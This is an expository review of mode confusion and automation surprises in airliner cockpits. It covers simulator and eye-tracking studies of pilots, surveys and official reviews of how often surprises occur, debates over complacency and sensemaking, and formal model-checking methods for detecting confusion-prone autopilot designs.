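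The pilots in the experiment made the errors this account predicts. Five of the 20 thought they could leave approach mode by engaging another pitch mode, such as altitude hold or vertical speed, and four thought a different roll mode would work. Altogether, 14 suggested at least one method that would not have worked. On a real flight, this mistake could delay a crew at a bad time, because the most likely reason for leaving the mode is an urgent instruction from a controller. One crew in the survey had been told to stop descending and turn left 90 degrees. They tried altitude hold and heading select, neither engaged, and they finally switched off the whole autoflight system.

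Forgetting is probably not the full explanation. Sarter and Woods found that the six pilots who had just been trained remembered the exceptions no better than the 14 who had been flying the line. Six pilots are too few to be sure, but the result suggests that many pilots had never properly learned the exceptions, rather than losing them through disuse. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a presentation from Boeing's human factors group, supports this. It reported that training for a new aircraft type covered only the basics of the automation and left pilots to learn the rest on the job, where they had no teacher and the system gave them too little feedback to work out its structure.

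An unfamiliar exception can have severe consequences. Sarter and Woods describe the crash of an Airbus A320 short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. On that aircraft, selecting a lower altitude normally changes only the target, but doing so while the aircraft is levelling off at the previous target also puts the autopilot into OPEN DESCENT, with the engines at idle. The pilot did this, apparently by accident, and the crew realized what had happened only ten seconds before impact. Sarter and Woods infer that he did not know the aircraft was already within 200 feet of the earlier target. If so, he was wrong about the current mode and might have made the same selection even if he had remembered the rule.

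### A newer aircraft in a fuller simulation

The results from the 737-300 trainer might have depended on an unrealistic setting or an awkward older design. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) ran a full-mission simulation, which reproduces a complete flight with its normal duties, on the more highly automated A320. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred, but the kind of failure seemed to have changed, with more opportunities for pilots to intervene too late, or not at all, when the automation did something they did not want.

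These are the errors of omission described earlier. Sarter and Woods thought the shift might be due to the A320's greater autonomy and the tighter links between its subsystems. They were right to be cautious, because comparing the A320 with earlier aircraft also means comparing different studies with different scenarios. The evidence that surprises persisted is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. That persistence indicates that the problem was not peculiar to the 737-300, although individual figures, such as the 13 pilots who misunderstood an autothrottle with a 64-knot threshold, apply only to aircraft with that rule.

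### Following the pilots' eyes

Around 2000, Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois ran an experiment that, unlike this work, used an eye tracker to record which display each pilot was looking at. Mumaw's presentation describes the plan. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with an experimenter as the other pilot. After the flight, they took a test of their knowledge of the automation.

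The experimenters had a controller take the aircraft off its programmed path, so that the pilot had to re-engage the right modes afterwards. They also made the annunciator show a false label three times, twice for pitch and once for the autothrottle, to see whether the pilot would notice.

The most informative result comes from a 2007 study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, which Mumaw and Billman describe in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*. During cruise, the 747 was in VNAV ALT, a mode that holds the present altitude. The pilot needed VNAV PTH, which follows the computed path and starts the descent at the planned point. The labels differ by three letters, and the aircraft behaves the same way in both modes until it should start descending.

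Four of the 20 pilots restored the correct mode in time. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the label for the wrong mode but done nothing about it, and seven evidently had not looked at it. If the four successful pilots also read the label, as seems likely, only four of the 13 who looked at it acted. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain the failure.

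This result separates two failures that are usually hard to distinguish from an accident report. A brighter label might have helped the seven pilots who did not look, but it would have done little for the nine who looked and either did not register which version of the mode they were in or did not know what it would do. The numbers are small, but they are evidence against explaining mode confusion by inattention alone. They also make it more plausible that a pilot on Asiana 214 could have read HOLD and still expected more thrust.

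The pilots in this experiment looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at indications of what the automation was set to do. They often did not check that a mode they had selected had engaged, and often missed changes the system made by itself. Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker tracked the eyes of airline crews in 2006 and likewise found that the crews relied little on the annunciator and kept track of the autopilot in various other ways.

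It is reasonable for pilots to watch speed and altitude, which show what the aircraft is doing in any mode and let them catch many errors without reading a label. This could not work in the 747 scenario, because speed and altitude were exactly what they should have been in cruise, and only the mode label indicated that the descent would not begin.

### Looking, noticing and understanding

Eye-tracking studies often report the share of time a pilot spends looking at each display. Mumaw and Billman point out that this average leaves out the timing of glances, which is what matters when a mode changes. On an A320 or a 777, a box appears around a new mode label for ten seconds. A pilot who glanced at the labels once every 30 seconds, regardless of what the aircraft was doing, would see the box only about one time in three. Later glances would still show the new label, but nothing would mark it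 as new.

Pilots can also look at a display without taking in what it shows, and Mumaw and Billman list several reasons. Pilots' minds wander during long periods of monitoring, and a complicated radio instruction may hold a pilot's attention while their eyes are on a display. People also overlook things they do not expect. In a well-known psychology experiment, viewers concentrated on one part of the action in a video, and nearly half missed an unexpected event, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

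Eye tracking can also make pilots appear less aware than they are. It records what they look at directly, but they can notice movement, such as a rapidly changing airspeed scale, at the edge of their vision. Peripheral vision is less likely to help with a mode label, which is small and still and has to be read.

For these reasons Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with evidence of what pilots say, what they know when questioned and, above all, what they do with the controls. In the 747 experiment, eye tracking alone would have suggested that the nine pilots who read VNAV ALT were monitoring successfully. Their failure to act showed that they were not, and a knowledge test could help explain why.

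The results also suggest why telling pilots to look around the cockpit more often may do little. Pilots cannot watch every display continuously, and the modes hardly change for long stretches of a flight. Sarter and Woods argued that a pilot has to predict when a mode will change in order to look at the right label at the right time. A pilot whose mental model lacks an exception has no reason to check the annunciator when the exception applies, and may misread it if he does. The same gap can therefore produce both failures seen in the 747 experiment. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) makes a similar point, describing monitoring as making sense of a situation rather than scanning it.

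Both the 737 and the 747 experiments tested one pilot at a time, with a member of the research team in the other seat. In an airline crew, the second pilot might catch the mistake, so a full crew's error rates would probably be lower. It is less clear how much a second pilot helps. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, noted that researchers had mostly studied individuals who were flying the aircraft and had paid very little attention to the pilot monitoring. A second pilot with the same training is likely to have some of the same gaps, such as not knowing that altitude hold does not work once approach mode has captured both beams.

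## How common automation surprises are, and what explains them

Simulator experiments show how pilots handle situations chosen to cause trouble, but not how often such situations arise on ordinary flights. To find that out, researchers have questioned pilots, observed them from the cockpit jump seat, and searched accident and incident reports. The results consistently show that surprises are common and seldom harmful, but they give no single rate.

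### Three surprises a year

The best estimate for routine flying comes from *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017), a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots. Each pilot experienced about three surprises a year on average. Fewer than 10 per cent of cases led to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong speed, altitude or path. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight control modes and during duty periods of over eight hours.

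A second paper on the same survey, de Boer and Dekker's *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), reports that pilots heard about the survey through their union, pilots' websites and pre-flight briefings. The questionnaire asked about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 of them described an event. The median pilot had 7,500 flying hours and made 28 flights a month. That is about 336 flights a year, so three surprises a year is roughly one every 110 flights.

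Many of the events were probably trivial. One pilot explained that if a crew programs a new approach while already flying one, the aircraft can turn back towards the start of the approach. The pilot knew why this happened but was still surprised for a fraction of a second.

If a pilot has three automation surprises a year and one in ten leads to an undesired state, the pilot will experience an undesired state about once every three years. This matches the less frequent end of de Boer and Hurts's estimate that a reportable event occurs once every one to three years.

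Only one case involved damage to the aircraft, which is too few to support an estimate. A rate of one in 180 would mean about three damaged aircraft a year among these 200 pilots, which is hard to believe. The one case may have been chance, or some pilots may have described their most memorable surprise instead of their latest. If they did, the 10 per cent figure is also too high.

Like the earlier questionnaire on the 737, the survey also misses any confusion that the pilots never discovered.

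### What the official reviews counted

The FAA reviewed cockpit automation after the Nagoya accident. Its team read research and accident and incident reports, and met manufacturers, airlines and pilots' associations. In its report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), the team said it heard a "universal message of concern" about mode awareness on every aircraft type it considered, from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. This testimony is good evidence that the problem was widespread, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurred. The report also says crew error was cited as a major factor in two-thirds to three-quarters of all accidents, but that figure covers errors of every kind.

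*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a joint working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, updated the review and added counts. Reviewers categorised 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 voluntary reports from pilots and controllers. They identified automation behaviour that the pilots had not expected or could not explain in 46 per cent of the accidents, 60 per cent of the major incidents and 38 per cent of the voluntary reports.

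The group's figure for mode selection errors is less reliable. The main text says investigators cited them in 27 per cent of the accidents, which would be seven of the 26. An appendix says the reviewers identified only two. The appendix may be counting kinds of error, since its table lists two descriptions, but the report does not reconcile the numbers.

The group also obtained data on 9,155 normal flights, collected by trained observers riding in the cockpit. In a sample of more than 2,200 flights, observers rated the crew's management of automation as poor or marginal in 9.65 per cent of take-offs and climbs and 11.53 per cent of descents and landings. The way pilots used modes contributed to 41.4 and 45.1 per cent of those ratings, respectively. Multiplying these figures suggests that observers saw a mode-related weakness in about 4 per cent of climbs and 5 per cent of descents.

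| Evidence | Who made the judgement | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Dutch pilots | The pilots, from memory | Surprises | About 3 per pilot per year, or 1 in 110 flights |
| 26 accidents | Reviewers reading investigators' reports | Unexpected or unexplained automation behaviour | 46% |
| 20 major incidents | Reviewers reading investigators' reports | The same | 60% |
| 734 voluntary reports | Reviewers reading pilots' and controllers' accounts | The same | 38% |
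| Observed flights | Trained observers in the cockpit | Mode use that contributed to a poor or marginal rating | About 4% of climbs and 5% of descents |

According to RASG-PA (2022), a regional safety group of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a study from the Americas found that confusion over mode selection could lead to aircraft flying with too much or too little energy. The study did not measure this hazard in the same way. The group issued its first advisory on the subject in 2012 and was still warning airlines ten years later. The working group's counts are older than that warning, since its voluntary reports end in 2007 and it used only accident reports available by July 2009.

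### Why the figures do not add up to one rate

The observers' 4 or 5 per cent and the Dutch pilots' one flight in 110 can both be right, because they measure different things. An observer can record a badly chosen mode even if it surprises nobody, and a correctly selected mode can still surprise the pilot.

The accident figures have a different problem, because they run in the opposite direction from the question most people want answered. The 46 per cent is the share of accidents that included a surprise, not the share of surprises that led to accidents. The two are related as follows:

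P(accident | surprise) / P(accident) = P(surprise | accident) / P(surprise)

The left side is how many times more likely an accident is on a flight with a surprise than on an average flight. Entering 46 per cent and one in 110 on the right gives about 50, but this is not a usable estimate. The working group selected accidents that involved control of the flight path and left out others such as collisions that began with an aircraft straying on to a runway, so its share of surprises is higher than it would be among all accidents. Its reviewers also defined surprise differently from the Dutch pilots. The group warned that its percentages do not represent frequencies of occurrence.

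Reviewers found unexpected automation behaviour in 38 per cent of the voluntary reports but inadequate understanding of the automation in only 5 per cent. For the accidents, the figures were 46 and 34 per cent. Inadequate understanding may appear more often in the accidents because investigators have more evidence than a pilot writing from memory, and perhaps because they are more willing to find fault with a crew's knowledge. But the difference would also arise if pilots noticed the surprise and not the gap in their knowledge that led to it.

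### Complacency or sensemaking

De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to compare two explanations of automation surprises. One was the complacency model, which Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed in 2010. According to this model, reliable automation encourages people to trust it too much and check it too little, so they lose track of the situation. Every uneventful flight strengthens the habit, but even one failure can sharply reduce the trust. Parasuraman and Manzey allow for the influence of the machine and the circumstances, but they measure the operator against a standard of how a person ought to distribute attention.

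The sensemaking model, which Rankin, Woltjer and Field published in 2016, treats the crew and aircraft as one system. Pilots use their current understanding of the situation to interpret what they see and to anticipate what will happen next. They may overlook or explain away signs that do not fit, until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. The pilots are then surprised and have to form a new understanding while still flying the aircraft. On this account, even competent and attentive pilots will sometimes be surprised, because the feedback is weak and nobody's knowledge is complete.

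An analyst using the complacency model to explain Asiana 214 would emphasize that the crew did not check the airspeed often enough, while one using the sensemaking model would emphasize that HOLD had been harmless earlier in the approach and the speed at first looked right.

De Boer and Dekker derived three different predictions from the models and compared them with the pilots' answers.

| Question | Complacency model | Sensemaking model | Pilots' answers |
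|---|---|---|---|
| Did the surprise reduce your trust in the automation? | Yes, considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change; 9% reported a reduction in the upper half of the scale |
| Who discovered it? | An alert or the other pilot | The pilot | 89% discovered it themselves; 7% were alerted by a system and 5% by the other pilot |
| What caused it? | Too much trust, or loss of awareness | Lack of knowledge | 63% named a system malfunction, 24% a wrong manual input and 19% a lack of knowledge |

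The researchers concluded that the sensemaking model fitted on all three points. The statistical tests add little support, because they show only that the answers were not spread evenly over the options, and neither model predicts an even spread. If every pilot had reported a complete loss of trust, the result would have been just as significant.

The trust result is also compatible with complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey said only that one failure may greatly reduce trust, and 41 per cent of the pilots reported some reduction. Pilots who are surprised three times a year may have adjusted their trust long before the latest surprise.

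The result on how surprises were discovered depends partly on the survey's question. It asked pilots about a time when they had exclaimed at the automation, so it was likely to collect events they had noticed themselves. A complacent pilot would also notice many errors, but later. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that pilots may prefer to remember solving the problem themselves.

The result on causes is the weakest. Only 19 per cent of pilots named a lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems, so the conclusion relies on treating reports of "system malfunction" as misunderstandings by the pilot. De Boer and Dekker argue that certified aircraft systems seldom fail, so most pilots who reported a malfunction were probably describing equipment that was working as designed. That is plausible for some of them, but the working group's observers found that malfunctions of some kind posed a threat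 on 20 per cent of normal flights. The altimeter on Turkish Airlines 1951 was also faulty.

The percentages also make complacency look rarer than it was. Pilots named excessive trust or complacency in 38 cases. The paper's figure of 12 per cent for these is a share of all 315 causes, since pilots could name several for one event. The 63, 24 and 19 per cent are almost certainly shares of the 180 events, because as shares of the 315 causes the last two would leave almost nothing for the remaining options. As a share of events, complacency comes to 21 per cent, slightly more than lack of knowledge, and loss of situation awareness to 14 per cent.

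So the survey is good evidence of how pilots experience surprises but little help in deciding between the models. *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, provides better evidence. They asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which the automation had behaved unexpectedly. Depending on the event, between 19 and 86 per cent gave a complete and correct explanation. The pilots' success was unrelated to their flying experience, experience with automation or where they had learned about it.

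Mauro and colleagues found that how well pilots explained an automation event depended heavily on the event and not on the pilot's background. If surprises were mainly due to careless individuals, differences between pilots should matter more than differences between events. The finding therefore supports the view that some parts of the automation are hard for almost anyone to understand. It does not show whether the cause is the design or a gap in everyone's training, and it may not fully apply to flight, where pilots have to monitor events rather than explain them at leisure.

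De Boer and Hurts found that experienced pilots are surprised less often. This may be because they learn what the aircraft tends to do in a given situation, even if they don't learn why.

The complacency and sensemaking models overlap more than the dispute suggests, because a gap in a pilot's knowledge can itself lead to poor monitoring. But the complacency model gives priority to how people monitor, while the sensemaking model gives priority to what the aircraft gives them to interpret.

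### Too much automation or too little feedback

Donald Norman, whose study of slips had included mode errors in text editors, argued for changing the feedback machines give their users. In *The "Problem" with Automation* (1990), he attributed the trouble in cockpits to automation that could take over the work but could not handle every abnormality or keep people informed. He disputed the common complaint that cockpits contained too much automation.

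He supported this with a thought experiment. One captain hands control to the autopilot and another to the first officer. Both captains have stopped flying, so from their point of view the task is equally automated. Suppose the aircraft then gradually becomes unbalanced, for example because fuel is leaking from one wing. The autopilot silently corrects for this, perhaps until it can correct no further, whereas a first officer would probably warn the captain that the aircraft kept pulling to one side.

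The example shows that a person can delegate a task and stay informed. But the two captains are delegating a simple task, so complexity may still cause problems. A system with more modes has more to report, and each report takes attention. A pilot who hears about every small correction may stop listening.

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that displays had shown only the current state, with nothing to help pilots predict what came next, in 27 per cent of accidents and 30 per cent of major incidents. It found that automation was too complex in 12 per cent of accidents and 35 per cent of major incidents. There are too few cases for these figures to favour either explanation, and one event could count under both. De Boer and Hurts found that complex modes produce more surprises, which suggests that poor feedback is not the whole explanation. The working group recommended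 both fewer, simpler modes and better feedback.

### Whether the terms explain anything

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel raised a more basic objection in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), arguing that terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" sound like causes but only rename the outcome. Suppose an investigator says a crew failed to notice that their airspeed was falling because they had lost situation awareness. If the only evidence for that loss is that they failed to notice the airspeed, the explanation is circular. Dekker and Hollnagel added that explanations using such terms are hard to prove wrong, and that people easily stretch the terms to cover situations they were never meant for.

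The working group's reviewers found reduced situation awareness in 58 per cent of the accidents. The category covers cases where reliance on automation reduced the pilots' awareness, "resulting in incorrect decisions and/or actions". This definition combines the supposed cause, the mental state and the error, so the percentage cannot show that one led to another.

Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008) that researchers can measure these states separately from performance, that experiments can refute claims about them, and that different states call for different remedies. For example, an experimenter can stop a simulation and ask a pilot where the other aircraft are. Because a pilot may answer well and still fly badly, or answer badly and be lucky, a low score taken before an error is evidence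 about the error's cause and not just another name for the error.

The reply is convincing for experiments that take such measurements. It is less convincing for an accident report that infers complacency from the crash, because nobody measured the crew's attention beforehand and the investigator knows how the flight ended. Complacency is difficult to establish even in the laboratory, because a researcher needs a standard for how often someone should check a display before saying they checked it too seldom. De Boer and Dekker also note that researchers have found no strong link between how much people say they trust a system and how little they monitor it.

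Dekker helped make the charge and later helped test the complacency model. In their discussion, de Boer and Dekker repeat that terms like "complacency" only blame the operator. This does not invalidate their data, but it is a reason to examine how they interpreted the answers about malfunctions.

The term "mode confusion" has the same problem. The working group's report treats it as a cause in its analysis of voluntary reports, where it is one of the weaknesses that contributed to events. Its analysis of observed flights instead treats it as an effect, listing it with speed and altitude deviations as an adverse consequence. Combining the two analyses could therefore lead a reader to a circular explanation.

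When used carefully, however, "mode confusion" is more specific than "complacency" because it describes the machine as well as the pilot. The aircraft can record its mode, and an experimenter can ask the pilot about it before anything goes wrong, as Sarter and Woods did in their 737 experiment. Some of their pilots answered correctly, so the test could have shown that pilots weren't confused. A claim of mode confusion can also be disproved after an accident, as at Nagoya, where the captain's words show that he did not misread the mode.

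The term "mode confusion" describes a crew's error but does not explain why their belief was wrong. An investigator still has to find the cause, which might be a hidden condition, an ambiguous label, poor training or inattention. The broad definition used here could also be applied too widely, as the dispute over Lion Air 610 showed.

The term is therefore still useful as a description that investigators can check, provided they say which belief was wrong and what the machine was actually doing. Without those details it is not an adequate conclusion, particularly when the only evidence for the belief is the accident itself.

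## Mathematical tests for mode confusion in a design

After an accident, investigators have to compare what the crew believed with what the machine was doing. Engineers can make the same comparison before a system is built, if they describe both precisely enough. According to Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, designers focus instead on how software turns inputs into outputs and on technical problems inside the computer.

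Around 2000, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann devised a systematic way to check whether an operator's understanding of a machine can ever differ from what the machine does. Degani had already described a car's cruise control as a set of states and transitions. The new method adds a description of what the operator thinks the machine does and compares the two descriptions.

### Running the two descriptions together

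The machine's description takes the form already used for autoflight systems, m′ = f(m, u, x). The operator's model has its own states and rules for moving between them. It changes state only on events the operator can notice, such as pressing a button or seeing a new label.

The analyst then decides which differences matter for the task. A pilot who has to level off at an assigned altitude needs to know whether the aircraft will do so, but not which mode is controlling the climb. For this task, the machine's states fall into two classes, depending on whether the aircraft will level off at that altitude.

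A joint state is a pair, one state of the machine and one of the operator's model. The analyst starts the two together, applies every possible event to the pair, notes which new pairs result, and repeats this until no new ones appear. Degani and Heymann look for three faults among the pairs:

- In an error state, the operator's model is in one class and the machine is in another. Air Inter 148 is an example if the captain believed he was in flight path angle mode.
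- In a blocking state, the machine can change to another class in a way that the operator's model omits. The Turkish Airlines crew's model had no rule that could put the autothrottle into retard flare at 2,000 feet.
- In an augmenting state, the operator's model includes a change that the machine cannot make. Some of the 737 pilots thought altitude hold would get them out of approach mode after it had captured both radio beams.

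A simplified model is good enough for the task if the machine and the model can never reach a joint state with any of these faults, so the model can leave out a great deal. But the operator can safely treat two machine states as one only if they belong to the same class and every event takes them to states that the operator can also treat as one.

The display has to make this possible. Degani's car did not, because its controls looked the same in two states that belong to different classes. Degani and Heymann later reversed the method, using the machine's description to generate an interface that would meet the condition.

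Bredereke, in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, gives a similar condition in the language of process algebra, a branch of computer science that describes systems by the events they take part in. A "failure" here is a sequence of events together with a set of events that the system can refuse afterwards. If R is the machine as the user perceives it and M is the user's mental model, both reduced to what matters for safety, there is no mode confusion when:

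failures(R) ⊆ failures(M)

The machine breaks this condition if it does something the model rules out, or refuses something the model requires it to accept. These faults resemble Degani and Heymann's blocking and augmenting states. Bredereke does not need a separate condition for a wrongly named mode, because he defines a mode as a potential future behaviour. Two labels that lead to the same future behaviour therefore name the same mode.

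### A lost altitude capture

NASA researcher Everett Palmer described a suitable test case in *"Oops, it didn't arm"* (1995). It was one of five altitude deviations that occurred when twenty-two airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Rushby retells it in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002).

The crew had abandoned a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet when a controller cleared them to 5,000. The captain dialled in 5,000 feet, which armed the altitude capture, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute in vertical speed mode. At 4,000 feet he pressed the button for IAS (indicated airspeed), a mode that uses pitch to hold speed, and the capture remained armed.

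Three seconds later, the autopilot began to level off. The pitch label changed to ALT CAP (altitude capture) and the armed label disappeared, as it does in any normal capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode, with no capture armed or in progress. As the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed altitude hold, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

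Four autopilot states are enough to work through the case by hand: climbing with the capture armed, capturing, climbing with no capture, and holding altitude. The pilot's model can have three: climbing to a limit, climbing without a limit, and holding altitude. In the pilot's model, changing the vertical speed affects how fast the aircraft climbs but not whether it stops climbing, and the start of the capture does not appear.

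Starting from a climb with the capture armed, the two can reach six of the 12 possible pairs:

| Autopilot | Pilot's model | How the pair comes about | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing, capture armed | Climbing to a limit | Starting point; changing the vertical speed leaves it as it is | Yes |
| Capturing | Climbing to a limit | The aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Yes |
| Holding | Holding | The aircraft reaches 5,000 feet and the pilot has not touched the wheel | Yes |
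| Climbing, no capture | Climbing without a limit | The pilot later selects a new climb without arming a capture | Yes |
| Climbing, no capture | Climbing to a limit | The pilot changes the vertical speed during the capture | No: belief and machine part here |
| Climbing, no capture | Holding | The aircraft passes 5,000 feet | No: the automation surprise |

The fifth pair is an error state because the pilot expects the aircraft to level off and it will not. It is also an augmenting state because the pilot's model still includes levelling off, which the autopilot can no longer do.

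The fault is treating the armed climb and the capture as one state. They belong to the same class because the aircraft will stop at 5,000 feet in both. But turning the wheel cancels a capture and doesn't disarm an armed climb, so an adequate model of this autopilot would need separate states for them.

The captain could not have saved the capture by reading the annunciator before he acted, because a tenth of a second is too short to read a label and stop a hand that is already moving. He must have decided to turn the wheel while the capture was still armed. He could have caught the error afterwards, when the labels showed vertical speed and nothing armed. At 4,000 feet per minute, he had about 13 seconds before the aircraft reached 5,000 feet. His remark suggests he still didn't know that the capture had armed and begun before he cancelled it.

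### Searching every state by program

A model checker is a program that searches all the states a system can reach for any that break a stated rule. If it finds one, it prints the sequence of events that led there. Rushby used Murφ, a model checker from David Dill's group at Stanford University.

He described the autopilot with two variables, its pitch mode and whether the capture was armed. A third variable recorded whether the pilot expected a capture. Six rules could change them: the pilot's selection of vertical speed, IAS or altitude hold, a press of the capture button, the aircraft's approach to the selected altitude, and its arrival there. The program had to check that one statement stayed true:

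pilot expects a capture ⇔ (capture armed or pitch mode = ALT CAP)

The four pitch modes and two possible values for each of the other variables give at most 16 combinations. The program took 0.24 seconds on a late-1990s computer to find the sequence that had surprised the captain. Rushby then changed the logic and reran the search several times.

| Logic tested | Sequence the program found | What goes wrong | Next change |
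|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Arm the capture, approach the altitude, select vertical speed | The pilot expects a capture that the autopilot has dropped | Keep the capture armed until the autopilot enters altitude hold |
| First repair | Arm the capture, press altitude hold | The autopilot drops the capture, but the pilot expects it to work when the climb resumes | Let altitude hold suspend the capture without cancelling it |
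| Second repair | Arm the capture, approach the altitude, press the capture button again | The pilot thinks he has cancelled the capture, but the aircraft still levels off | Ignore the capture button while the autopilot is capturing |
| Third repair | None | Nothing: the two agree in all seven reachable states | None needed |

The first repair removes the captain's surprise. If he turns the wheel during the capture, the autopilot returns to a climb with the capture still armed, and then captures again. A pilot can now treat the armed climb and the capture as one state. Rushby changed the machine to match the simple model, so the pilot doesn't have to learn a more complicated one.

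Nancy Leveson and Palmer had already found the original fault by examining a formal description of the autopilot by hand, and they proposed this repair. The repair introduced the problem with altitude hold. They had not reported that problem, but Rushby also found it in their description. They did warn that the repair might conflict with other aims of the design, and that the autopilot might switch rapidly between pitch modes. That seems a real risk if a pilot asks for 4,000 feet per minute close to the selected altitude, because the autopilot would switch to that rate and then immediately start to level off again.

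Rushby did not know whether his description matched a real DC-9 or MD-88. For example, he chose to have the same button arm and disarm the capture, and the problem in the second repair depends on that choice. His results are therefore good evidence that the method finds faults and checks repairs with little effort, but they do not show which faults the real autopilot had.

He also tested a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the capture could flip at any moment. He added a light that came on whenever the capture was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. The program found no errors, but Rushby had relaxed the test so that the pilot's belief had to match the machine's state only after the pilot acted. He argued that the match matters then because the pilot needs to predict the result of the action.

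That argument covers errors of commission but not errors of omission. Suppose a pilot wrongly remembers arming the capture and lets the aircraft climb. She takes no action, so she never consults the light, and the aircraft flies through its target altitude. The relaxed test would pass this design.

### Six features that invite confusion

Leveson and several colleagues took a different approach in *Analyzing software specifications for mode confusion potential* (1997). They did not describe the operator at all. They drew on past cases to list features of a design that tend to confuse people, so that reviewers could look for them in a specification. There are six broad categories, each of which has an example among the cases already described:

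- An ambiguous interface lets one entry or display mean two things, as "33" and "3.3" nearly did on Air Inter 148.
- Inconsistent behaviour means that a function works in most situations but not in one that looks similar. The 777's autothrottle woke up at low speed when a pilot had disconnected it, but not when it was in HOLD.
- An indirect mode change happens without an explicit instruction from the operator, as when Palmer's autopilot began its capture.
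- A limit on the operator's authority stops a command from taking effect, as with the 737's altitude hold button after the capture of both beams.
- An unintended side effect is an extra change that comes with the one the operator wanted. On the A320, the button that switched the steering mode also switched the descent mode.
- A lack of appropriate feedback leaves the operator unable to see what the machine is doing. At Nagoya, nothing alerted the crew directly to the position of the stabilizer.

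The list has changed over time, and Rushby counted about 15 items on it. Using it doesn't require anyone to guess what the operator thinks, but it can't separate harmless examples from dangerous ones. For example, the invented climb to 16,000 feet included two indirect mode changes, and both did what the pilot wanted. A joint-state search reports such a change only if it can make the operator's model wrong.

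Another fault visible in the machine's description alone is non-determinism, where the same event in the same state could lead to two different modes. *Modeling And Specifying Requirements for Safety Critical Systems* (2013) reports that an automated check of 4,319 logical expressions defining mode transitions in a navigation system found 57 instances of non-determinism. In one, an input could switch the system from inertial mode to either of two others. An operator cannot have a correct model of that transition, because the specification does not determine which mode follows.

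Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, searched for this fault and for displays that didn't show the driver the system's internal state. They found 23 non-deterministic transitions, which they traced to three major ambiguities in the specification, and 52 transitions that broke at least one of their interface rules. Two manufacturers could correctly follow an ambiguous specification and build cars that behaved differently, so a driver who understood one car might misunderstand the other.

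### Too many states

Searching every state becomes difficult because each item added to the model multiplies the number of states. The hypothetical airliner has 480 combinations of roll, pitch and thrust modes. Adding ten independent on-or-off items, such as armed modes, would raise the total to about 490,000. Pairing these with an operator's model of 100 states could give 49 million joint states. In 2002, Rushby described searches of tens of millions of states as routine in other fields, so a search of this size would have been feasible. But adding altitude in steps of 100 feet up to 40,000 feet would multiply the total by 400, to about 20 billion.

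Real specifications can be larger still. The 2013 slides describe a weapons control panel whose requirements contained more than 250 variables. Even if each had only two values, 250 variables would have about 10⁷⁵ combinations. No program could check that many one by one, but some model checkers avoid doing so by using formulas to represent large sets of states.

Analysts therefore leave out details. Rushby replaced the aircraft's altitude with two events, approaching the selected altitude and arriving there. He did not require them to happen in the right order, so his description allowed sequences that are physically impossible. This simplification does not hide the kind of fault he was looking for. If the pilot's belief matches the machine's behaviour in every sequence the description allows, it also matches in a more realistic description that allows only some of those sequences. The extra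 sequences can occasionally cause a false alarm, which the analyst has to recognise and remove by adding detail.

A search of this kind also treats all reachable faults alike, however improbable. To address this, Bolton, Zheng and Kang later added the probability of human error to the analysis in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined a model checker with a simulation that includes timing and continuous movement, which a list of states leaves out.

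### A guessed operator

The more serious limitation is that nobody can look up the operator's mental model. Rushby thought this mattered less than it seems, because the aim is to find error-prone designs, not to describe any particular pilot. An analyst can take a plausible model from training material, and a mismatch between it and the design is worth investigating even if some pilots have a more accurate model.

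This method is good at finding faults but poor at ruling them out. It found none in the third repair, but that result applies only to pilots who have the mental model Rushby assumed. Mauro and colleagues found that pilots varied widely in whether they could explain the same event, so a design that suits one plausible model may still surprise many pilots.

Bredereke reduced the guesswork by interviewing a user of an autonomous wheelchair called Rolland. He worked out the wheelchair's actual requirements from its program code. The two descriptions came to 1,200 lines in a formal language called CSP, and a commercial program then compared them. An interview is better evidence than an assumption, but one user's model may not be typical, and people leave out beliefs they are unaware of.

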